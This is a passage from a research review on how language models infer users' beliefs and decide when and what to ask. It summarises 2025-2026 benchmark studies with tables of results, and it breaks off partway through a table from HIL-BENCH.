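Success with and without correct beliefs in the study by Yin and colleagues. The timetable columns use beliefs laid out as structured data.

Qwen3.5-27B finished 30 of 40 household jobs when it was told what people believed, and 22 when it wasn't, so not knowing people's beliefs was an obstacle for this model. The same information didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, which never assigned anybody a task in 35 of the 40 jobs. Yet Qwen3.5-9B was right 216 times out of 218 when it was told what a person believed and asked where that person thought an object was. The three commercial models had little room to improve. Each figure comes from one run, so a difference of one or two jobs means little.

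### Forecasting and teaching

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can infer a speaker's state of mind and use it to predict how a conversation will continue. It used transcripts of real conversations involving counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, 14 models read part of a conversation and chose the best description of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how much they trusted the other person. In the second, the models saw only these descriptions and chose which of four continuations came next.

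GPT-5 was right 93% to 95% of the time on the first task, depending on the type of conversation, but only 15% to 17% of the time on the second, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Most of the other models showed a similar gap. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, scoring 98% to 99% on the first task and 80% to 87% on the second.

Random guessing would score about 25%, so something must have drawn GPT-5 to the wrong options. GPT-4o had written them, and the researchers wanted them to closely resemble the real continuation. When they replaced these options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-5's accuracy rose to between 62% and 95%. Human checkers also struggled to agree on the second task, and the researchers discarded almost half its questions. On 20 of the remaining questions, a professional counsellor scored 100%, while an expert co-author and Gemini 3 Pro each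 scored 80%.

The counsellor's score suggests that the questions have right answers, but 20 is a small sample. The task is also harder than an assistant's usual task, because an assistant can normally read the conversation. Yadav and colleagues report that accuracy rose steadily as they restored parts of the conversation.

In another experiment, the researchers showed Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to a weaker model, Mistral 24B, whose accuracy on the counselling conversations rose from 6% to 60%. GPT-5's reasoning raised it only to 7%. They had hidden the letters of the answer options, but the reasoning still went through the options and ruled some out. Mistral may therefore have copied Gemini's conclusion without learning how to reach it.

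*Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture. In the study, models help a simulated learner cross a network of points, each worth a certain reward. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route it can find. The model sees the full network and the learner's route, and may reveal one connection. A learner who passes up a large reward probably doesn't know how to reach it, so a good teacher reveals a connection that leads to it.

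The researchers compared each model's choices with several formulas. One describes a teacher who infers which connections the learner is missing and reveals the one that should help most. Another describes a teacher who just points to the largest rewards and ignores what the learner knows. The first formula best fit most models' choices. People were more divided. Some taught in the first way, and others used simpler rules.

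This is evidence that models can act on what someone else knows without being told to, in a task where the learner's goal is obvious. In Qiu and colleagues' flight task, the model had to infer the user's preferences, but there was no uncertainty about what the user knew. The hotel request combines the two problems. A user who picks the old hotel may like it or may not know that the office has moved, and the model can't tell which from the choice alone.

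Before models chose what to teach, Harootonian and colleagues also had them list three connections that the learner probably didn't know. In earlier work, this exercise made people better teachers, even after they stopped doing it. The models listed sensible connections, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Perhaps they were already inferring what the learner didn't know, so writing it down didn't help.

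### Making the user's state explicit

Developers can also have a separate program keep track of beliefs. UserHarness records, step by step, what each character in a story has seen, what they believe and what they are trying to do. It follows simple rules. For example, an event changes a character's beliefs only if they could observe it, and a message changes only the beliefs of those who receive it. A language model translates the story into this record and helps check the answer, but it can't freely override the record.

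Qian and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5.4's average accuracy on five story tests from 73% to 96%, and that of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 51% to 92%. Claude Opus had the highest average, 95.94%. When the researchers let models overrule the record, accuracy fell because the models often rejected correct answers. Most of the remaining errors were on harder questions, such as what one character thinks another believes, what someone will do next, and what they are trying to achieve socially.

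Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, used explicit mental states to train models. One program simulated a user whose goals, mood and concerns changed during the conversation. Another, called the Oracle, had access to this hidden state and wrote the assistant's replies. They then trained small models on those replies and on questions about the simulated users, without giving the models the hidden state.

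The trained models were better at respecting preferences that a user had mentioned earlier. On PrefEval, which tests this, Qwen2.5-7B's score for written replies rose from 23% to 57%, still well below the 91% that GPT-5-mini scored without this training.

The Oracle may have the same drawback as the all-knowing assistant in Qiu and colleagues' study, since its replies can depend on things the user hasn't revealed. Comparing the Oracle with a teacher that has to infer the user's state would show how much this matters.

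Models that got better at serving users didn't always get better at reasoning about beliefs. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on BigToM, a set of stories about what characters believe and how they will act. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 13 percentage points on the belief questions and Llama 3.1 8B by 25. OLMo-3-7B gained 27 points on PrefEval but lost 8 points on BigToM's belief questions and 7 on its questions about actions.

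### Story characters, real users and their choices

Sceptics can reasonably object that story-based tests reveal little about how well a model would help a real user. Qian and colleagues provide good evidence for this. A version of UserHarness that used only rules, with no language model, scored 100% on ToMi, a widely used set of false-belief stories. The researchers had refined the rules using the test stories, but not the answers, so the perfect score mainly shows how regular those stories are. The same rules scored 7% on BigToM.

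Most of the people in these studies are also invented. The "users" in UserHarness are story characters, Yin and colleagues simulate coworkers and housemates, and Harootonian and colleagues simulate learners. Mind2Dialogue trains on simulated users and tests belief reasoning on story characters. *DialToM* uses real people, but they were talking to one another rather than to an assistant. Suzgun and colleagues and Nguyen and Salim come closest to an assistant's situation because the person addressing the model holds the false belief, but researchers wrote that person's statements. The contrast between models' results on "I believe" and "Mary believes" suggests that success with characters may not carry over to users, even when the underlying question is the same.

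Models can also predict people's choices well without any theory of mind. Schwager and colleagues' fine-tuned models predicted news readers' reactions well without being given descriptions of what the readers believed. OLMo's results suggest the same, since it became better at following preferences but worse at reasoning about beliefs. Patterns in past choices may be enough for an assistant that recommends articles or films.

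Past choices are not enough to show what a person wants when that person is mistaken about the facts. A user might keep booking a hotel because it is near an office, not knowing that the office has moved. A model trained on past bookings would correctly predict that the user will ask for the same hotel. But the user would probably choose differently after learning of the move, and the assistant can't tell this from the bookings unless it knows why the user made them.

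Yin and colleagues' household task shows how much tracking beliefs can matter. They ran three simple programs on 43 jobs. The program that directed people according to what they believed finished 42. The one that used the true locations of objects finished only 13, since an instruction based on an object's true location may be of little use to someone who doesn't know the object is there. The third had people explore first and finished 39. An assistant that tracks beliefs poorly may likewise be able to compensate by giving people a chance to notice their own mistakes. If it included the office's current address when it asked the user to confirm the hotel, the user could spot the problem.

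## How much a model's questions reveal

An assistant that asks a user to confirm a hotel learns almost nothing if it could already predict that the user would say yes. If people answer yes/no questions correctly, a question's expected information gain depends only on the probability that the answer is yes, so guessing games are convenient for measuring how good a model's questions are.

### Ten questions for 1,024 items

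Suppose a player has ten yes/no questions to find one item among 1,024, all equally likely. The uncertainty is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and a yes/no question yields at most 1 bit on average. The player therefore needs a full bit from every question, which means halving the remaining items each time, from 1,024 to 512 to 256 and so on down to one.

If only a fifth of the answers are yes, each question yields

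H_b(0.2) = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.72 bits

Ten such questions remove 7.2 bits. That leaves 2.8 bits, equivalent to about seven equally likely candidates, so the player usually has to guess. The number of remaining candidates varies widely between games. In about one game in nine, all ten answers are no and 110 candidates remain, while four yeses are enough to identify the item. The same habit does less harm in a short game with 16 items and four questions, where about two candidates remain.

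### Guessing cities

In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had small open models identify a secret city among the world's 40 most populous by asking up to 30 questions. Identifying one of 40 cities takes 5.3 bits of information, so no player could average fewer than 5.3 questions. One version of the game showed the model which cities remained, while the other showed it only the conversation so far.

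| Model | Reasoning | Games won, list visible | Bits per question, list visible | Games won, no list | Bits per question, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | No | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | Yes | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |

Results from the city game of Pedrozo and colleagues.

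Reasoning in writing before each question helped Qwen3-8B whether or not the list was visible. For the larger Qwen model, it made little difference when the list was visible but a large difference when it wasn't.

Bad questions only partly explain the low scores in games without a list. By the end of an average game, Qwen3-8B without reasoning had gathered 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, which would usually leave one or two cities, yet it won only 8% of its games. The turns it wasted by not naming the city also lowered its average gain per question.

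The researchers also examined the questions that the reasoning models considered before choosing one. The models chose the best of these in only 19% to 36% of turns. This resembles Piriyakulkij and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 could write good questions but could not reliably rank the best one first.

However, the comparison is too harsh. When the larger model could see the list, the best question it considered would have gained 1.40 bits on average, which is more than any yes/no question can be expected to gain. The researchers apparently scored each question by the answer it would actually have received, which the model couldn't know. For example, this method would rank "Is it Tokyo?" as the best question whenever the city is Tokyo.

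### Splitting Wikipedia in half

In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had much stronger models play a guessing game. The questioner sees between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and has just enough yes/no questions to find the target if it wastes none, from two for the smallest set to ten for the largest. A second copy of the same model sees only the target paragraph and answers the questions. Six models played 68 games each, with the same targets and almost exactly the same paragraphs.

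| Model | Yes answers to the opening question | Bits implied by that share | Games with a wrong answer | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 1.00 | 7.7 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | 0.98 | 5.0 | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 34% | 0.92 | 2.5 | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 1.00 | 13.0 | 72% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44% | 0.99 | 9.7 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 0.76 | 32.7 | 41% |

The table shows results from Potash's Wikipedia game. Three of the models checked the answers, and the fourth column averages their counts, excluding the counts models gave themselves.

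GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 asked opening questions that divided the paragraphs almost evenly. In sets of 64 or more paragraphs, about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's questions and a fifth of Kimi K3's asked about the letters of the article's title, such as whether it began with a letter in the first part of the alphabet. A player can count titles and split them exactly in half, which is much harder with categories such as "people" or "places". Three of the other models never asked about letters.

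About a fifth of Claude Opus 5's opening questions got a yes, but many of the answers were wrong, so its questions may not have been as lopsided as those of the player in the worked example. All three judges agreed on 34 mistakes, and 32 of them were a "no" that should have been a "yes", often about something in the paragraph's first sentence. In seven games, the answering copy denied that a paragraph about a person was about an individual human being. In games with 16 paragraphs, other models opened with almost the same question and won six to eight of their eight games, while Claude won one.

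The share of yes answers can also overstate how much a model's questions reveal. If half the questions have a 90% chance of a yes and half have a 10% chance, the overall share is 50%, but each question yields only 0.47 bits. Potash didn't measure how each question divided the paragraphs, so the "full bit" for GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 is an upper estimate. It is also based on 68 opening answers per model.

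The other five models lost 84 games in total. In 52 of these, every answer was correct, but the questions never distinguished the target from the paragraph the model guessed. Wrong answers account for another 30. With 1,024 paragraphs, the five models won 22 of 40 games. A blind guess would succeed about once in a thousand. To win as often as the models did, a pair of copies has to get each of its ten questions and answers right about 94% of the time.

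These results count against the claim that language models in general ask poor questions. The best models of 2026 can divide a long list almost evenly when they can see it and are told to. Potash's prompt gave them that instruction, so the game measured what they can do on request. It had no human players for comparison. It also used only one set of paragraphs at each size, so the order of the top five models means little. The best models' main remaining weakness is telling similar candidates apart near the end of the game.

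### When several facts are missing

A model can be good at dividing a list without knowing what an underspecified request leaves out. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack one fact, and the model has to choose a question that would supply it. If Janet had some eggs and ate one, for example, the model should ask how many she started with. Leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly over 80% of the time in grade-school mathematics but less than half the time in logic and planning. They sometimes chose the wrong question for problems they could solve once given the missing fact.

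*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to problems that lack several facts. Its test, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the paper, k is the smallest number of missing facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts turned out to be.

In one of their examples, a player knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to identify any of the four, so k is 3. A lucky player may need fewer questions, since only the shark has gills.

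The researchers ran each problem with different hidden answers, so a model couldn't succeed by always guessing the most likely one. They also recorded whether the model had gathered enough information to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer was right. This matters because a model can often guess correctly. On an earlier medical test, a model with 30 billion parameters got 60% to 70% of cases right without asking any questions.

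For the logic problems, the models first had to say how many facts were missing, from none to four. They almost always recognized that something was missing, answering "none" for only 0.6% of the problems. But when two or more were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

The models were also bad at picking out the facts they needed. No model chose exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little. When they could ask one question at a time, they often answered before they had enough information. Yet they solved the logic problems when the researchers supplied every missing fact, so poor reasoning from the facts doesn't explain these failures.

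A poor first question did little harm if the model kept asking. The researchers compared attempts in which the model asked for a needed fact in its first question with attempts in which it did so only in its second. For 12 of 14 models, the rates of gathering enough information in the two cases were within five percentage points of each other. Models that asked more questions also did better, especially when more facts were missing. Persistence may not have caused their success, though, because better models may be better at both choosing questions and knowing when to continue.

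MT-InfoSeek also includes Twenty Questions, in which models write their own questions. Most models narrowed down the candidates quickly but struggled to tell the last few similar ones apart, as in Potash's game. The researchers also gave the same finished conversations to different models and asked each to name the answer, and stronger models did better. A model can therefore ask good questions and still lose because it uses the answers poorly.

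The study covers GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash but not the newer models in Potash's game, so it can't show whether those models also stop too early. If they do, an assistant might notice that a flight request lacks a departure time, ask about that, and then book an unsuitable flight because it didn't find out about luggage or connections.

### What models consider worth asking

Without a puzzle to solve, a model has to judge what is worth knowing. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, studied this judgement in 11 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the probability that a model would say "yes" when asked whether a piece of information was worth pursuing for a given purpose. The information came from short arguments that people had written about 71 controversial topics, such as school uniforms.

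The models often disagreed, and most correlations between their scores were between 0.2 and 0.6. All of them scored an argument about multi-party systems highly when the purpose was to discuss such systems, but when the purpose was to discuss collectivism, some scored it near 1 and others near 0.

De Lima and Yang then simulated interviews about a person's views. At each of 100 steps, the model scored seven views that the person might hold, and the program asked about the highest-scoring one. The simulated person randomly confirmed it or didn't. Four of the seven views usually came from the current topic, so the model could explore that topic further or move to another.

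What the interview covered depended heavily on the model. Phi-4-mini touched on 23 topics on average and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 45, while picking views at random covered 33. Neither broad nor narrow coverage is better in itself, because a recruiter may want to hear about one job in detail or about all of them briefly.

The models also scored views that closely resembled one the person had already confirmed. When the prompt explained that repeated information was less valuable, seeing the earlier answers lowered Qwen2.5-14B's average score for such views from 0.82 to 0.26. Without that explanation, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. Qwen2.5-7B didn't give repeats lower scores even with the explanation. One of Handa and colleagues' participants complained that a chatbot kept asking the same thing. A chatbot that does this may therefore have access to the earlier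 answer and still rate the question as worth asking.

This simulation didn't use questions written by models or answers from real people, and it left out the large commercial models. It does isolate the judgement of which information matters, which guessing games don't test because every bit is equally useful in them. De Lima and Yang give the example of a recruiter who could ask whether a candidate is willing to relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer can provide one bit, but only the answer about relocating is likely to matter for the job.

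### Informative questions that change nothing

Suppose an assistant is choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant that have the same wine list. It assigns a 60% probability to the user preferring the Italian one. If a right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, booking the Italian restaurant now has an expected value of 0.6.

The assistant could ask whether the user prefers red or white wine. If both are equally likely, the answer gives one bit of information about the user's tastes. But the assistant would book the Italian restaurant after either answer, so the expected worth stays at 0.6. Asking "Italian or Thai?" gives slightly less information, 0.97 bits, but raises the expected worth to 1.

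The value of information captures this difference:

VoI(q) = E[max U(a | answer)] − max U(a)

Here U(a) is the expected worth of action a given what the assistant believes now, and U(a | answer) is its expected worth after an answer. In each term, the assistant takes the best available action, and E averages over the possible answers. The wine question has a value of 0 and the restaurant question a value of 0.4. If the effort of answering is equivalent to a loss of 0.05 for the user, the assistant should ask about the restaurant. If it is equivalent to a loss of 0.5, the assistant should book without asking.

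Even a relevant question has no value if none of the possible answers would change the assistant's decision. Say the assistant is choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant, is 90% sure that the user would prefer the Italian one, and asks whether they like spicy dishes. Suppose that 90% of people who would prefer the Thai restaurant say yes, and so do 30% of those who would prefer the Italian one. The probability that the user would prefer the Italian restaurant falls to 75% after a yes and rises to 98% after a no. The question yields about 0.1 bits of information on average, but the assistant books the Italian restaurant either way.

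In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this calculation at every turn. A language model assigns a probability to each possibility, predicts how the user would answer each candidate question, and estimates how each answer would change the probabilities. The assistant asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. Otherwise, it acts.

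They tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses, predicting flight choices and shopping from incomplete requests. The flight task used Lin and colleagues' data, in which the assistant sees five earlier choices and predicts the next one. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal, and the assistant asked questions for longer before committing to a diagnosis. A rule that stops at a fixed level of confidence, such as 80%, can't adjust in this way because it doesn't take into account how much a correct answer is worth.

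The method matched or beat every alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The researchers chose the best settings for the alternatives after seeing their results, which gave those alternatives an advantage. With Gemini, however, the method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high.

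| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Scores on the combined animal and diagnosis games with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the study by Dong and colleagues.

At the highest cost, the assistant did worse than the best alternative, which was to ask nothing. An accurate calculation shouldn't produce this result on average, so Gemini probably overestimated the value of its questions. Its probabilities were also less well calibrated for the diagnoses than for the animals. Value of information is a better target than entropy, but calculating it requires accurate probabilities and knowledge of what a good outcome is worth to the user.

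*When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a simpler score to show the trade-off between asking and guessing. The model asks about k of a user's n preferences, guesses the rest and gets B wrong, and the user's utility is n − k − B. Each question lowers utility by one, as does each wrong guess. If each preference has only two options, a model that guesses sensibly is wrong about any one of them at most half the time. Asking about a preference therefore lowers expected utility unless the answer also helps the model guess others. For instance, learning that someone travels with a small child could reveal their preferences about seats, connections and departure times at once. The paper also considers other penalties for asking, and a question with a smaller penalty doesn't have to reveal as much.

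### Questions that people can answer

Wrong answers make a question less informative, so the question that divides people most evenly isn't always the best one to ask. An evenly split question yields only 0.12 bits if 30% of the answers are wrong, while a question to which one person in five would say yes yields 0.72 bits if everybody answers correctly. A model can therefore learn more by asking travellers whether they mind changing planes than by asking whether they would pay more than $43 for each hour saved, even if the second question would divide them more evenly.

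People may also misunderstand a question because the model writes it from its own point of view. In Potash's early trials, a questioner asked whether the subject was "primarily associated with Spain rather than Italy". The questioner mentioned Italy only because another candidate was Italian, but the answering copy saw only a paragraph about a Spanish company and said no. Potash compares this to a lapse in theory of mind. After the prompt forbade such contrasts, none appeared in a sample of 12 questions. An assistant makes the same mistake if it searches for flights and asks "Would you rather avoid Newark?" before the user has seen any routes.

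Open questions let people decide what to mention. *GuessingGame* (2025) found that open questions yielded more information than yes/no questions, though Meta's LLaMA model seldom asked them unless prompted to. With better prompts, this weaker model could match or beat stronger ones, which suggests that its apparent weakness was partly due to how it asked questions by default.

An open question may also reveal something that wasn't on the assistant's list. The restaurant assistant might ask, "Is there anything else I should know?" and learn that one guest uses a wheelchair and can't manage the stairs at the Italian restaurant. De Lima and Yang give the example of a job candidate who unexpectedly mentions having worked at NASA, which opens a new line of questions. A formula that ranks questions by how well they separate known possibilities can't include the value of discovering an unknown one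 unless the list leaves room for it.

### From puzzles to preferences

*QuestBench* leaves out preferences because no question about them is universally right. This makes its scores reliable but limits what they show about helping a user. *BED-LLM* similarly objects to a method that treats each preference as either true or false, because real user profiles can be vague.

Puzzle results carry over best to preference tasks with the same structure. Finding out which of ten phone cases a shopper wants is much like identifying a secret paragraph, and a model that can split Wikipedia articles evenly can probably split phone cases too. It couldn't split them alphabetically, though, because asking whether the shopper's favourite case has a name between A and G would halve the list but confuse the shopper.

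Preferences may also be easier for a model to work out than puzzles. It can start with good guesses about what most travellers want, whereas one random paragraph is no more likely than another. A near miss can also still be useful, since a person's second-favourite film is almost as good a recommendation as their favourite, while naming the wrong city loses a guessing game. This may partly explain why plain prompting came closer to the Bayesian method on films than in Twenty Questions in *BED-LLM*'s tests.

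*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) directly compares performance on hidden electronic circuits and film recommendations, using a published set of puzzles that includes both. The strongest model in the original results worked out only about 40% of the circuits. Its counterpart did much better on films. After ten questions about pairs of films, its recommendation ranked on average 16% of the way down the simulated user's list of 40 unseen films, compared with halfway down for a random pick. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but the circuit result alone would be a poor guide to how well models can recommend films.

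Li, Chang and Garcia also trained a small model to ask better questions in these games. When they left one kind of game out of the training, the model improved little on it. At least in a model of that size, asking good questions seems to be a collection of separate skills, so practice on circuits may help little in a conversation about films. Even the film test is an artificial puzzle, because its "user" is a formula with eight fixed weights, so misunderstandings never occur.

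## Whether models ask when they should

The rules of a guessing game require the model to ask questions, but an assistant that books hotels usually has to detect that information is missing and decide whether to ask for it before it can word a question. A model that can halve the possible answers with each question in a guessing game may therefore still never ask a traveller anything.

Suppose a user who always books three-star hotels wants rooms for a university reunion and mentions that they might spend more this time. The assistant replies with a list of three-star hotels. It may have missed the remark, or it may have noticed it and continued anyway. Researchers can distinguish these cases by asking a model directly whether something is unclear, or by having it choose between possible replies, and then comparing the result with what it does without such prompting.

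### When an old preference may no longer hold

The reunion comes from a test conversation in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*. The paper classifies a user's preference as established if they have stated it and not contradicted it, uncertain if they have only hinted at it or been ambiguous, and revised if they have since signalled something different.

The researchers first found out what people want an assistant to do in each state. For each of 500 dialogues, written in one of five languages, three people picked the reply they preferred from several that took different approaches.

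| Approach | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask an open question | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledge a change and adjust | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Replies that people preferred in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*.

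People chose one of the two kinds of question 55% of the time when the preference was uncertain and 4% when it was established. They were reading somebody else's conversation, so they didn't have to answer the questions they chose. An approach counted as suitable if it was in the group that people clearly favoured in that state. Offering options counts as suitable under uncertainty, so a model can do well on this test without asking anything.

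Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, then wrote replies at 25,006 points in other conversations, which language models had generated for 250 invented users. A jury of three models judged which approach dominated each reply. In a separate test, the eight models chose from four ready-made replies, two of which were suitable. In a third test, the researchers told the models which approach to take before they wrote a reply.

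| | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing freely | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Choosing from four replies | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| Writing with the approach supplied | 96.4% | 93.1% | 94.0% |

Suitable replies, averaged over eight models.

The models could carry out every approach and could usually pick out a suitable reply, but they often didn't produce one on their own. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62% suitable replies under uncertainty and 68% after a revision. Opus 4.7 gave 45% and 66%, and the small Qwen3-8B gave 22% and 24%. The usual mistake was to act on the old preference, which was the dominant approach in 59% of replies under uncertainty.

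The gap between choosing and writing is smaller than it looks, because guessing would score 50% on the multiple-choice test. If a model guesses whenever it can't tell which replies are suitable, a score of 82% means it could tell in about 65% of cases, which is still far above the 37% for writing. For established preferences, the same correction gives 81%, and the gap disappears. The researchers also kept only turns where a model playing the user ranked both suitable replies above both unsuitable ones, so the choice was probably easier than it would be in a real conversation.

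The score for free replies may also be too strict. Under uncertainty, 91% of these replies acted on the old preference at least in part, often adding a question or alternatives. A reply that listed three-star hotels and then asked whether to look at more expensive ones would fail if the list dominated, though many users would like it. When the researchers gave credit for any suitable element, the average score under uncertainty rose from 37% to 48%, and GPT-5.4 reached 66%.

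Users may be dissatisfied even when a model takes a suitable approach. Under uncertainty, the simulated users accepted 66% of Opus 4.7's replies and 52% of GPT-5.4's. But choosing the right approach seems to matter, since supplying it raised average acceptance from 44% to 59%, about the level for established preferences.

Prompting hardly helped. Explaining when to use each approach raised the share of suitable replies under uncertainty by 3.0 percentage points, and telling the models to reason step by step raised it by 2.7. Worked examples raised it by 3.5 points but lowered the share for established preferences by 3.4, so the models had mostly become more cautious in general. A summary of which preferences were established, uncertain or revised added just 0.4 points. The models therefore had trouble deciding to check a preference even when they were told it was uncertain.

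Results from probing four open models fit this explanation. The probes could read the state of a preference from the models' activations 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but removing or amplifying that signal barely changed the replies. As in the flight and timetable experiments, a model can encode information about the user without using it.

Training worked better than prompting. The researchers trained the same four models on about 24,000 turns of generated conversation with other invented users. Rewarding good replies raised the average share of suitable replies across the three states from 48.0% to 55.5%. The share rose to 65.5% when the researchers also rewarded the models for having internal signals of their next approach that matched people's choices in that state. About a third of the replies were still unsuitable, and the test judged suitability by the same standard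 that the training had rewarded.

The main weakness of the study is that language models wrote the conversations, played the users and judged the replies. Human annotators checked 500 cases and largely agreed with the model jury about which replies were acceptable, with a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The tested models also read a description of each invented user along with the conversation, which may have encouraged them to act on that information. An assistant helping a real user might have less information and be more careful, though nobody has tested this with the same method.

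### Ambiguous questions that models answer anyway

Questions of fact can be ambiguous too. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, including 575 that human annotators had marked as ambiguous. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they answered it, and a judge model recorded whether they asked anything back.

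| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked back: ambiguous questions | Asked back: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |

Five of the ten models tested by Su and Cardie.

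No model asked about more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but don't reveal it unless asked. Their table is better evidence that models rarely ask than that they recognize ambiguity. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but it said the same of 62% of the clear ones. With both kinds of question weighted equally, the ten models' accuracy at telling them apart ranged from 51% to 62%, and guessing would score 50%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most questions, but it asked about clear questions just as often as about ambiguous ones.

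The task also discouraged questions by telling the models to answer directly. A model that followed this instruction and named all three actresses would have handled the ambiguity well, but the judge model would have recorded this as an ordinary answer. The study also tested older models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, so it can't show what current ones do.

In the same paper, most models asked even less when the prompt included Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate for ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages contained facts about Annie, but they couldn't reveal which film the user had in mind. An assistant with access to search results or a user's old emails may likewise find plenty of relevant material and fail to notice that only the user can resolve the ambiguity.

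### Users who have already replied

The instruction to answer seems to have mattered a great deal. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models 1,020 ambiguous requests, such as "Help me write a report", and had them decide at each turn whether to ask or answer. Asking was always the correct first move, and the models did so between 53% and 89% of the time. GPT-4.1 asked 78% of the time, though it had asked about fewer than 1% of Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions. Differences between the requests may explain part of that gap, but it is too wide to be explained by a fixed reluctance to ask.

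Each request then led to six conversations with simulated users. One user answered the clarifying question precisely, and another refused to clarify. The other four were vague, went off topic, contradicted themselves or got a fact wrong. The model was supposed to get on with the task after the precise answer or the refusal, and to ask again after the other four replies.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, but their results also show many models asking too much. The small Qwen 2.5 7B fits their conclusion, since it asked again after only 37% of the vague replies. After a user had declined to clarify, however, seven of the ten models asked again more often than not, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 86% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 63% of the precise answers. Some of those extra questions may have been reasonable, since a user who names a report's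 topic precisely may not have mentioned its length, but asking again is harder to defend when the user has just refused to answer.

The paper also reports that models do worse as a conversation goes on, but much of this decline may come from the scoring. GPT-4.1 was right 77.7% of the time on the opening turn and 72.1% of the time after the user's reply. The product of these two rates is 56.0%, close to its reported second-turn score of 56.9%. For all ten models, the product is within a percentage point of the reported score. The second-turn score seems to count a conversation as correct only if the model was right on both turns, which would lower the score even if models did equally well on each.

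### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent often can't tell what information is missing until it has started a task. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, built 300 programming and database tasks in which human annotators had removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of necessary information. One task involves counting "quick pit stops" in motor races, but neither the request nor the database defines "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. If a question targets one of these problems, the colleague supplies the necessary fact. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

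| Model | Task | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Programming | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
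| GPT-5.4 Pro | Programming | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
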